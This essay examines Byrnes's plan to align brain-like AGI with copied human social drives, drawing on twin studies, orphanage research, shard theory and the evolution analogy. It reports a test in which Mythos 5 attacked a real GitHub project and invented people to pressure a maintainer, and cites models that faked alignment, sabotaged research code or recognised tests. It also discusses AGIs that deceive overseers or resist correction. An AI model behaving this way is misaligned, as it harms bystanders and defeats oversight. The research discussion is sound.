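In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills. The institute had told it to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. The test conditions were unusual. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off.

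Researchers at the institute then replayed the incident, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. They gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, but the model attacked just as often. When asked, it often agreed that the attack would do harm. While working, it told itself that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

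The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), treats this as motivated reasoning and possibly a failure of alignment training to carry over from conversation to action. The institute also replayed the incident with models from several companies, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 continued the attack. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, however, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*), while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time.

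This is strong evidence that a model can learn the right answer from text and training and still not act on it, but weaker evidence that a copied drive would do better. In Byrnes's account of dehumanisation, people with ordinary sympathy can avoid discomfort by persuading themselves that a victim does not count. An AI with Sympathy Reward and a task to finish might have even more reason than Mythos 5 to decide that it was not dealing with a real person.

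Other tests have gone better. AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research and refused to help with such research much less often than earlier models. The institute could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. The same doubt applies to the replays of the July attack, in which newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

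### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Byrnes agrees that language models are often nice, but he attributes this to a kind of imitation that people don't do. He holds that people always imitate out of some desire, which comes ultimately from innate drives. A person may see a friend take an apple from a cupboard and want one too, or may take up skateboarding because he admires the older children who do it. A language model needs no such desire, because pretraining directly trains it to produce the kind of text people have written.

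If Byrnes is right, a model's niceness lasts only as long as imitation dominates its behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, including methods that no human writer would have thought of or approved. Developers depend on it to give models skills that can't be learned from text. Byrnes expects that as they use more of it, models will act less like humans and more like the indifferent reward-seeker in his scenario.

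Some recent evidence fits this prediction. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks used in real training went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. The models cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share their developers' aims, and tried to undermine the research project's own code. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 also produced biased reasoning more often than Anthropic's less capable models, but comparing a few models cannot separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effects of their other differences.

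Other evidence counts against it. After a separate set of incidents, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. It did find that such reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, and tentatively attributed the decline to changes in its reinforcement learning and alignment training. If that is correct, reinforcement learning can also make a model behave better, and what is rewarded matters more than the amount of reward.

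That conclusion helps both sides. Developers of language models would still have to design good rewards, as Byrnes says, but they might write them in English without drawing on neuroscience. Byrnes himself remarks in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that it would be surprising if the best plan for aligning AGI turned out to be the one that imitates biology.

### Whether a more brain-like AI will replace language models

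Byrnes's second reply is that the success of language models may not matter for long. He defines general intelligence as the ability to work out what one does not already know, and he thinks exams mostly reward knowledge. Small groups of people have invented languages from nothing, and humanity invented science without a teacher. Byrnes thinks there is a fairly simple method behind this, which the cortex uses and language models lack. He says companies compensate with vast computing power and a great deal of engineering. Once someone finds the method, he expects an AI that learns from its own experience to overtake language models quickly and with few resources. Such an AI would not have absorbed human behavior by predicting text, so its reward function would have to supply its motives.

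Several researchers and organizations are working towards AI of roughly this kind, though not all of them want to copy the brain. The Astera Institute, Byrnes's employer, funds research on how the brain produces intelligence and on AI that uses the same principles. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, bases his software on a theory that the cortex consists of thousands of similar units that each learn a model of the world. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn continually from experience and regards human text as the wrong starting point. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds world models, and has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. None of these efforts has produced a system that rivals the best language models across a wide range of tasks.

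Language models improved greatly in 2026. They now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Byrnes cannot attribute the proofs to exam technique, because nobody knew them beforehand. A defender of his forecast could answer that mathematics is unusually easy to reward because a computer can check a proof, whereas few other problems can be checked this way. Byrnes's own example of what language models will never do is to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. No model could have passed that test within a year, so the progress of 2026 weakens his forecast but does not refute it.

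His forecast also combines two predictions, and one could be right without the other. Language models might reach general intelligence and still be replaced by a cheaper method, perhaps one that they helped to discover. Byrnes's project would then still be relevant, but the situation would differ from the one he plans for. In his *Notes*, he assumes that brain-like AGI arrives in a world much like today's, with many weaknesses for a superintelligence to exploit. Highly capable language models might already have found and repaired many of those weaknesses, and they might help with the neuroscience. But if their good behaviour was only a habit of imitation that had worn off by then, they would themselves be dangerous.

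### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could already test the claim about imitation. They could take one pretrained model, give several copies different amounts of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, and measure how often each copy does something that it would call harmful if asked. Half of the copies would also get rewards based on written principles. If more reinforcement learning made this behaviour more common even in that half, Byrnes's worry would be well founded. If the principles kept it rare, the critic would have a good reply to him, at least for models of that size. The researchers would need situations that the models did not recognise as tests, and AISI's results suggest that these are becoming harder to construct.

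Emotion vectors offer a second measurement. Sofroniew and colleagues compared one model's vectors before and after post-training and found them largely intact. They assumed, with some evidence, that each vector kept its meaning. Repeating the comparison over much longer reinforcement learning would show whether concepts such as "loving" still influence the model's behaviour or whether the model uses them only to describe other people.

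Neither experiment would show whether brain-like AGI is coming. The clearest confirmation would be a system that learned from scratch, without a library of human text, and then matched language models at unfamiliar problems with far less computing power. A language model that built Byrnes's company unaided would refute his claim about what such models can do, but not his prediction that something better will replace them. That prediction has no fixed deadline, so it could take a long time to refute.

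## How much of human kindness is instinct and how much is upbringing

If people become kind mainly through experience, an AI with copied human drives could still turn out unkind. Byrnes thinks an AGI needs both suitable social instincts and suitable life experience, and that together they would give it kind goals. He doubts that experience alone is enough, because people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth as members of the family, and the stories often end with somebody badly hurt. He also doubts that instinct alone is enough, citing feral children and the children of Romania's orphanages.

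Almost everyone in this debate agrees that both instinct and upbringing matter. They disagree about how much detail the genes supply, and so about how much kindness a programmer could get by copying them.

### Shard theory

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022. They argue that a person's values are "shards", influences on decisions that build up through rewarding experiences and become active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The sight triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends.

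Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot directly supply human values because nobody can predict which neurons will hold a learned concept (the symbol grounding problem). He credits conversations with Pope and an essay by Byrnes for this point. He infers that genes cannot build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, cheating on a partner, or a person of higher status. They could build a detector for cute faces, because it can connect to retinal cells in predictable locations.

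Turner argues that an inborn circuit could not rely on finding the concept of a person in roughly the same place in every brain, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3.

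One reviewer found this argument confused, arguing that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts are connected to older circuits from the start. The reviewer gave the example that thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the chemistry of fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts. Byrnes's short-term predictors are a detailed proposal for how it could.

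Byrnes and the shard theorists therefore agree that the cortex starts without values, but they disagree about how complex the rewards are. Turner and Pope call them "crude". Byrnes thinks the reward circuitry is intricate and would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, though describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. If the shard theorists are right, designers would have less to copy but would have to rely more on training to make the AI kind.

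Beren (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, puts still more weight on learning. He draws on both Byrnes and shard theory, but argues that human values are primarily concepts in language, which people learn mostly from other people's words and only then tie to simple rewards. He calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. If it is broadly right, an AI could learn most of the content of human values from text, as language models do, and would need drives mainly to make it act on those values.

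### Miller's appeal to heritability

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory is a relatively "blank slate" theory that decades of research on twins and adopted children contradict. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on more than 14 million pairs of twins. Across 17,804 traits, the average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect.

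Twin studies compare identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. In the simplest version, researchers measure how closely the twins in each kind of pair resemble one another, as a correlation r, and calculate

heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

shared environment = 2 × (r for fraternal twins) − (r for identical twins)

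"Shared environment" means everything other than genes that makes children raised in the same home alike. If the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.5 and shared environment is 0. If the correlations are 0.5 and 0.4, heritability is 0.2 and shared environment is 0.3. The remainder, 0.5 in both cases, covers luck, experiences that only one twin had, and measurement error.

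Miller says the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin found this pattern in 2006, in parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. Genetic differences accounted for about 32% of the variation at age two and 61% at seven, while the share due to shared environment fell from 47% to 3%. Parents' ratings are a weak measure, since parents may rate identical twins' behaviour as similar because the twins look alike.

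Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour in 2002. They attributed 41 per cent of the variation to genes, 16 per cent to shared environment and the remaining 43 per cent to other factors. Family environment seems to matter somewhat more for antisocial behaviour than for the average trait.

Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and upbringing more directly. In 1984, Sarnoff Mednick, William Gabrielli and Barry Hutchings used Danish records to compare adopted sons with their biological and adoptive parents.

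| Parents with a criminal conviction | Adopted sons with a conviction |
|---|---|
| Neither biological nor adoptive | 13.5% |
| Adoptive only | 14.7% |
| Biological only | 20.0% |
| Both | 24.5% |

Whether an adopted son had a criminal record depended more on his biological parents' records than on his adoptive parents', even though his biological parents had not raised him. The link held for property crime but not for violence, so it is doubtful evidence about compassion. Among sons whose biological parents had a record but whose adoptive parents did not, four out of five had no record themselves.

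### What heritability does not measure

Heritability describes differences between people, so it cannot show how much of anyone's kindness comes from their genes. Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability*, gives the example that people have two arms because of their genes, but the heritability of the number of arms is low because most people who don't have two lost one in an accident. Moore and Shenk (2016) write that the equation behind heritability, which splits the variation in a population into genetic and environmental parts, is irrelevant to how any individual develops. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer warns in *Missing Heritability Revisited* against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that researchers only have to estimate more exactly.

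Nearly everyone in these studies has the same basic social instincts. Suppose an inborn drive adds 80 points to everyone's kindness and upbringing adds between 0 and 20. All the differences between people would come from upbringing, so the heritability of kindness would be zero. But an AI without the drive would score at most 20, even with the best upbringing, while a person with the worst upbringing would score 80.

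Almost every child in a twin study has a home, a language and people who care for them. A shared-environment estimate close to zero means that the ordinary differences between these homes have little lasting effect. A child, or an AI, may still need what the homes have in common.

In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope replied to Miller that shard theory is about how genes influence values and predicts no particular level of heritability. He guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Byrnes also accepts the twin studies. He thinks they are compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch, because people's reward functions differ for genetic reasons and each person gradually finds a way of life that suits theirs. For example, a child with an innate leaning towards authoritarian ideas may not show it until she meets someone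 who argues for them, which would help to explain why heritability often rises with age.

Miller was only partly satisfied. He distinguished a blank slate about mechanism from one about function, and thought shard theory was closer to the second because it ignores what human motives evolved to do. Evolutionary psychologists have long argued that genes can encode less by relying on regularities in the world. A child's genes need not describe gravity, because every child will experience it. Miller thinks that calling the result "learned" discourages people from asking what it evolved for. A drive copied into an AI may fail if it relies on a regular feature of human childhood that the AI's training lacks.

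The twin studies also do not show that the relevant genes act through drives. The genes might affect how fast parts of the cortex learn, as one defender of shard theory suggested for mathematical ability. They might also affect how other people treat a child. Byrnes repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. In that society, genes for red hair would correlate with low test scores, even though they do not act directly on the brain. Part of the heritability of kindness could likewise come from how people treat children who look or behave in a certain way, and copying reward circuits would not reproduce that part.

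### Why parents have so little influence

The twin studies count against the idea that ordinary good parenting is what makes people kind. Byrnes thinks parents matter most when a child might never discover an option alone. For example, a child from Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because most people have never heard of it. Parents and local culture also set defaults, such as a religion or an accent, that many people never change. But everyone thinks of being dishonest, and by adulthood, after about 200,000 hours of experience, a person has tried it and found it appealing or not. If this is right, a kind upbringing could not work by keeping an AI from ever thinking of lying.

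Parents also have poor control over what a child finds rewarding. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compares a parent's praise with the pleasure a child may take in defiant thoughts. That pleasure comes at the moment of the thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Praise comes only a few times a day, is often misdirected because the parent didn't see what happened, and may not please the child.

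Programmers would have more power to shape an AI than parents have to shape a child, because they write the AI's reward function and might learn to read its thoughts well enough to reward motives as well as acts. The weak influence of parents is therefore a poor guide to what programmers could do. However, programmers can use this power only if they know which thoughts to reward and can recognise them.

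### Children in Romanian institutions

Twin studies cover few children from terrible homes, so they cannot show what happens when the usual conditions are missing. The best evidence comes from Romania, where the Ceaușescu regime left very many children in state institutions. In the early 2000s, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 institutionalized children aged 6 to 31 months. They randomly assigned half to move to foster families and half to stay in the usual care.

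At age 12, children who had started life in institutions showed more callous traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings, than children who had always lived with families. Boys in the foster group were less callous than boys in the usual-care group, but the researchers found no such benefit among girls. Because the children were randomly assigned to foster or usual care, the result for boys is good evidence that care affects concern for others, although the sample was small.

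A British study led by Michael Rutter followed Romanian children adopted by English families. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Many of those who had stayed longer still had trouble with attention and social relationships as young adults, despite years in a supportive home. Roughly one in five had no such problems. Typical difficulties included being too friendly with strangers and misreading social situations, neither of which is the same as cruelty.

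These studies show that human drives don't produce normal social behaviour in all conditions. They don't show which deprivation caused the harm, because the institutions deprived children of food, stimulation and conversation as well as affection. Together with the twin studies, they suggest that children need some minimum of care and that differences above it matter much less. This would be encouraging for Byrnes's plan if it were also true of AI, because designers could get the AI's experience somewhat wrong. But nobody knows what the minimum would be for a machine with an approximate copy of human drives.

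### Infants who prefer helpers

If babies were kind before anyone could have taught them, that would strengthen the case for instinct. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes trying to climb a hill. Another character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the researchers offered the infants the two that had pushed, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

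A 2024 study by 37 laboratories did not reproduce the result. The laboratories gave a standard version of the test to 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 49 per cent chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

Older children do help spontaneously. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that 22 of 24 eighteen-month-olds helped an adult at least once with tasks such as picking up a dropped object, without praise or reward. But these children had already spent a year and a half among people who helped them. Byrnes's theory does not require newborns to be kind, because the predictors that link another person's feelings to reward have to learn first. So neither the failed replication nor the toddlers' helping is strong evidence for or against the theory.

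### Cultures and institutions

People who presumably have much the same instincts follow very different rules about sharing. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported on the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. A generous offer may come from fear of rejection, so offers are an imperfect measure of kindness.

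In a study published in 2013, Bailey House and colleagues gave sharing games to 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies. When sharing meant giving something up, young children behaved similarly in all six. In middle childhood, they began to behave more like the adults in their own society. This fits the idea that culture builds on a common starting point, although children could also behave similarly at four because their early experiences were similar.

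Gillian Hadfield, an economist who studies legal and social rules, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that values come from a continuing process in which groups decide what is acceptable and punish what isn't, through arguments round the fire, elders, courts and legislatures. She rejects the assumption that values sit in individual heads, where engineers could find and copy them. People can join almost any community and work out its rules by watching what its members punish. Hadfield wants AI to have this general skill, which she calls "normative competence", and is testing whether software agents do better at joining a group if they pay special attention to punishment. Some rules in her tests are deliberately silly, so that agents cannot guess them by asking what would be useful.

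Copied drives alone would not teach an AI a community's norms. Normative competence can't replace drives either, since a con artist needs to know what a community punishes. Hadfield also says that other primates lack shared norms, which people enforce even when the offence did not harm them. If so, part of the capacity for culture is presumably inherited, and Byrnes's Approval Reward is one candidate for that part. An AI with that drive would have a reason to care about the rules it learned.

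A reader suggested to Byrnes a stronger version of the cultural view, in which children may absorb kindness, without any reward, from surroundings that take it for granted. Byrnes replied that even in kind cultures, people think of being mean. They choose between kindness and meanness whenever they deal with someone, and he thinks their desires determine the choice. The reader accepted the main point but still thought culture might help shape the drives themselves.

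### Raising an AI in a loving family

If experience matters so much, developers might simply raise an AI as parents raise a child. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, recommends that alignment researchers look to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers, who already face the problem of passing on goals to independent minds. De Kai, a pioneer of online machine translation, titled his book on the subject *Raising AI*. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of the book, accepts the comparison with childhood but argues that he is wrong about who the parents are.

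In his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a loving upbringing would make an AI kind. He compares it to a science-fiction captain who finds the lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids, pulls it off and takes it back to his own ship, where it is connected to nothing. He argues that parental love affects children because evolution built machinery that responds to it, and that people overlook this machinery because every child has it. A lizard sent to college would not acquire a culture, because it lacks the machinery to do so.

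Yudkowsky adds that a conditional response is harder to build than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold. Similarly, an AI that becomes kind if its parents treat it well is harder to design than one that is always kind. When Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would still depend on how it was raised, Yudkowsky agreed that it would, but only in the ways its design made it depend.

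The objection is decisive against raising an AI of unspecified design and hoping it turns out kind. It is weaker against language models, which have picked up many human responses from text without programmers specifying them. But they learned these responses by predicting what people write, not by responding to affection.

David Jilk and his co-authors avoid the objection by installing human-like social drives first and raising the AI afterwards, so that the upbringing has drives to act on. Yudkowsky would still call this harder than building an AI that is kind however it is raised, and he considers it stupid and dangerous to build one that tests its limits as a naughty child does. But unconditional kindness is easier only for someone who can say precisely what kindness is, and Byrnes doesn't know how to install such a goal. He thinks a loving family would probably work for an AI that already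 had the right drives, but he doubts that it is necessary, practical or the best option.

### The cost of live contact

Byrnes's main practical worry is how long the training would take. An AI that learned 1,000 times faster than a person could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but it would still have to talk with people at their speed. Suppose it needed 5,000 hours of conversation, which a child would get from three hours a day over about four and a half years. Even if people talked to the AI in shifts around the clock, this would take about 30 weeks. If developers needed ten attempts to get the training right, the conversations would take nearly six years and the rest of the training about ten weeks.

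Byrnes suggests dividing the conversations among copies of the AI. With a hundred copies, the contact would take about two days, but no copy would have known anyone for longer than that. An AI running at full speed would also wait almost three hours, by its own clock, for a reply that took a person ten seconds. It could slow down to human speed, but either way its upbringing would have little in common with a child's.

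### Learning by watching

Byrnes would replace most of the live contact with sped-up video of people, and he considers watching an active process. A child at the edge of a game chooses whom to look at, guesses what they will do next and practises the moves later, and an AI could do the same with recordings.

There is evidence that babies learn much better from interaction than from watching. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to nine-month-old American infants and play with them over 12 sessions. The infants learned to tell apart Mandarin sounds that English does not distinguish. Infants who got the same material on video or as sound alone learned nothing measurable. Older children seem less dependent on direct contact. Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found in 2001 that two-and-a-half-year-olds learned new words about as well from overhearing a conversation as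 from being spoken to, though the speakers were in the room.

Neither study concerns kindness, and video may have failed for a reason specific to babies rather than to learning in general. A screen may not hold a baby's attention the way a live person does. If so, programmers could compensate by giving the AI a strong built-in interest in people on video, as Byrnes already proposes. The AI would still need some live contact to learn from people's approval.

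The same reader suggested a simulated family, which could run at the AI's own speed. Byrnes answered that the family is there to provide people who have real human values and can answer questions and react. Software could play that part only if somebody had already built an AI with those values. If the simulated parents' values were slightly wrong, he would expect each generation to drift further from human values.

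## Why training and lifetime learning are hard to separate

Plans to raise an AI on sped-up video and a little live conversation assume that developers will at some point finish training the AI and put it to work. In a learner modelled on the brain, that point is hard to identify. Writers also disagree about whether evolution or each person's life should count as the training of the human mind.

### Two places to put evolution

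In the first comparison, evolution corresponds to training. The score is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an animal leaves through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The human brain is the trained model, and a person's life, especially a modern one, corresponds to using the model after its release.

In the second comparison, a person's life corresponds to training, the adult to the trained model, and evolution to the engineer who wrote the code.

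| | Evolution as training | A lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| What gave the score | Copies of genes left behind | Innate drives, such as pain, hunger and sympathy |
| Counterpart of use after release | A person's life | None, since people learn until they die |
| What to expect of an AI | It will want things only loosely related to its training score | It will want things much like those it found rewarding |
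| Kindness to strangers | A failure of training | A success of training |

A childless woman who gives her savings to a hospital on another continent could be seen as a failure or a success of training, depending on whether the training was evolution or her own life. If it was evolution, millions of years of selection for leaving descendants produced someone who spends everything on people who don't carry her family's genes. If it was her life, her brain rewarded her when the people around her were happy, and she became the kind of sympathetic adult a designer might have wanted, one who cares about the happiness even of people she will never meet.

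Whether AI training is compared to evolution or to lifetime learning affects how much hope human kindness offers for Byrnes's project. If training is like evolution, kind people show that training for one thing can produce another. If it is like lifetime learning, they show that a certain reward function can produce kind adults, and programmers might write a similar one.

### The case against the evolution analogy

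In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes objected to the first comparison, mainly as a forecast of how people will build AI. In his reading, it assumes that an automated "outer" process searches for an "inner" algorithm, that the outer process does most of the design work, and that the inner algorithm is then intelligent without further help. He thinks any two of these assumptions might hold for a future AGI, but not all three.

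Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm of a brain-like AGI, rather than find it with an automated search that resembles evolution. One of his reasons is that engineers who borrow from nature, as the Wright brothers did, don't rerun evolution. Another is that automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer but rests on a few general principles, and people have written every successful one so far. They would also write the AGI's reward function, so they would do the work that evolution did for the brain.

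The assumption that the inner algorithm can work on its own also fails for people. Someone whose brain stopped learning at 20 would have amnesia and be unable to follow a long conversation. A person's knowledge at any moment works together with the process that keeps changing it, so the second column of the table has no counterpart to release.

Quintin Pope, a shard theorist, argues against using the analogy between evolution and AI training as evidence about values. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that every human starts learning afresh, so evolution did not train humans on the savannah and then deploy them in cities. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two training runs of nearly the same system on different data, so the differences between them don't show how a trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

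The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly race ahead of the methods that kept it safe, as human abilities raced ahead of evolution. Pope argues that this happened to humans because they began to pass on what they learned, almost all of which had previously been lost when each animal died. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, he calculates, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. Developers have no reason to put an AI through a vast amount of learning and then throw it away after each small change to the design.

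Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. Evolution can select only among existing differences, and people could not differ in how much they valued something they had no concept of. Babies soon learn to recognise friends, food and children, so drives can attach to these. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to care about people, since an AI that grows up with people will have a concept of them. Pope once gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight and evolution 4 per cent when predicting how an AI's values would relate to its training, but he later moved much of the weight to experiments on current AI.

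### What remains of the analogy

Yudkowsky has long used evolution to show that training on even a simple, exact score need not produce a mind that pursues that score. Soares adds that the mind may instead pursue something strangely specific, just as people like ice cream frozen but not melted. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a reason to expect such results. It argues that friendship, family love and romantic love blurred into general goodwill because evolution took shortcuts while human ancestors were not yet clever enough to work out explicitly whom it was advantageous to help. An AI trained on artificial problems and on predicting human text would take different shortcuts.

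*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, points out that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so readers have to imagine a person with goals before they can say it failed. The essay accepts that the argument can be made without this imagined person, by treating evolution as a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and claiming that humans don't try to minimise that loss. But this shows only that a trained mind can end up not trying to minimise its loss, not how often this happens or whether the result is harmful.

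The second comparison has a similar weakness. One of Pope's readers objected that human values are, by definition, whatever humans end up learning, so the fact that humans learned them proves nothing. Calling kindness a success requires saying what the drives were meant to produce, and nobody designed them to produce anything. If the aim was to maximise reward, people fail at that too. Pope gives the example of a button that would give someone endless pleasure but kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it because they want the relative to live more than they want reward. AI designers would welcome the same failure in an AI, since one that wanted only its reward signal would have no reason to care about people.

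Another reader suggested that evolution succeeded only by instilling easy desires, such as a taste for sugar, instead of harder ones, and that it had millions of attempts with little risk of a global catastrophe. Programmers can also choose desires that are easy to instil, but they may not have many attempts.

Byrnes prefers the second comparison but thinks Soares's worry still applies. He imagines a designer, Ev, who made the first humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them drives suited to the savannah, such as a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore, and then left them alone. She would now find people drinking cola, exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen, and taking drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them. Ev wrote the whole reward function, as AI programmers would, and the results would still surprise her. Byrnes expects that people will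 eventually let AGIs act and invent for long periods without detailed supervision, which would put the programmers in Ev's position.

This weakens Pope's reassurance. He says developers could repeat evolution's mistake only if they let a powerful inner learner run unsupervised, which he considers an absurd way to build AI. He is probably right about today's training methods. But a brain-like AGI that kept learning by itself in the world would be such a learner, unless its developers found a way to correct it along the way. Treating a lifetime as the counterpart of training therefore changes the question from whether values survive release to what a learner comes to value when its training has no clear end.

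### One algorithm for training and use

A language model's weights change during training and normally stay fixed while people use it. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a puzzle from economics, in which an AI has learned that raising the price of something usually reduces demand for it, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. A language model that encounters both claims during training updates its weights, but if it encounters them in a user's question, it has to reconcile them in its temporary internal activity, and its weights don't change. A brain-like AGI would revise what it knows in both cases and build on the revision later.

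Byrnes takes this as a reason to expect AGI to work by continual learning, since developers would only have to solve the problem of forming new ideas once. He may draw the contrast too sharply. He says when a person hears "I'm Fred" and uses the name a minute later, connections in their brain have already changed. A reader replied that some sedatives stop people forming lasting memories but still let them recall a name for a few minutes, which suggests the brain also has a temporary store. Byrnes was mildly surprised but kept his view. Even if the reader is right, there is no date after which a brain's lasting connections stop changing.

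He thinks continual learning makes AI more capable and much harder to make safe. He compares a well-meaning AGI to an honest politician on the day she becomes president. She wants to resist corruption for her whole term, but she can't dictate what she will want in three years. It helps a little if she gives an accountant her bank passwords and asks him to report anything suspicious, or meets regularly with a sensible friend. Likewise, an AGI may be trying to act ethically today, but it can't dictate what it will want after six months of reading, thinking and meeting people.

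Unlike a president, an AGI can be copied, so as a precaution developers could keep today's version and let it veto some of the later version's decisions. Byrnes calls this reasonable, perhaps even good, but sees two ways it could go wrong. The later version might learn to deceive the earlier one, or it might have become wiser, in which case the earlier one would hold it back.

### Why Byrnes starts by forgetting the childhood

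Researchers in reinforcement learning usually choose the environment in which an agent trains. With a continual learner, they choose only the initial environment, because everything the agent encounters afterwards also trains it. Byrnes compares the programmers to parents whose child moves to a distant city. She may have behaved as they wished while she lived at home, but after years away she settles into whatever habits suit her, which may be different.

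He therefore advises anyone who wants an AGI to stay aligned after long experience of the world to start by mostly ignoring its childhood environment. On this first approximation, the AGI ends up with the ways of thinking and acting that it finds most satisfying, which depend on its reward function and on what the world is like. Programmers control the reward function but not the world. This advice fits the results of the twin studies.

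Byrnes says the approximation is too simple, partly because of the Romanian orphanages. Another reason is that people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life. Given unlimited time and a chance to try every culture, each person might settle into the one that suited them best, but a lifetime is too short for that.

An AGI might have even less time, because Byrnes expects it to take irreversible actions soon after it becomes capable. If it builds a dangerous technology or disables its off switch in its first month, what it would have wanted in its tenth year doesn't matter. It may also be able to edit its own code and make an early desire permanent. In both cases its childhood matters because later learning cannot undo what it did with its early values. An AGI's childhood may also differ so much from any human's that the twin studies don't apply to it.

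Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) explains why an AGI would want to protect its early values. For example, a man campaigning to prevent nuclear war would turn down a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because he wants the campaign to succeed. Similarly, Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to crave cigarettes. An AGI could avoid experiences that would change its desires, or alter the setting that controls how quickly they update.

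An AGI's tendency to protect its current values is good only if those values are good. The AGI will protect kind values from corruption, but it will also resist its programmers' attempts to correct unkind ones. Byrnes treats the tendency as a very strong default with exceptions, because people often welcome changes in what they want and describe them as growing wiser. The tendency still makes the order in which an AGI acquires its desires important, and that order may depend on accidents of its training.

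### The updating dilemma

A brain-like AGI would learn facts and desires at the same time. Someone learns a fact when they hear that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, and a desire when they try a new activity, enjoy it and want to do it again. Programmers can't stop the AGI learning facts without making it useless, but they could stop it learning desires, or allow this only in some situations. Byrnes thinks both choices are dangerous, and calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

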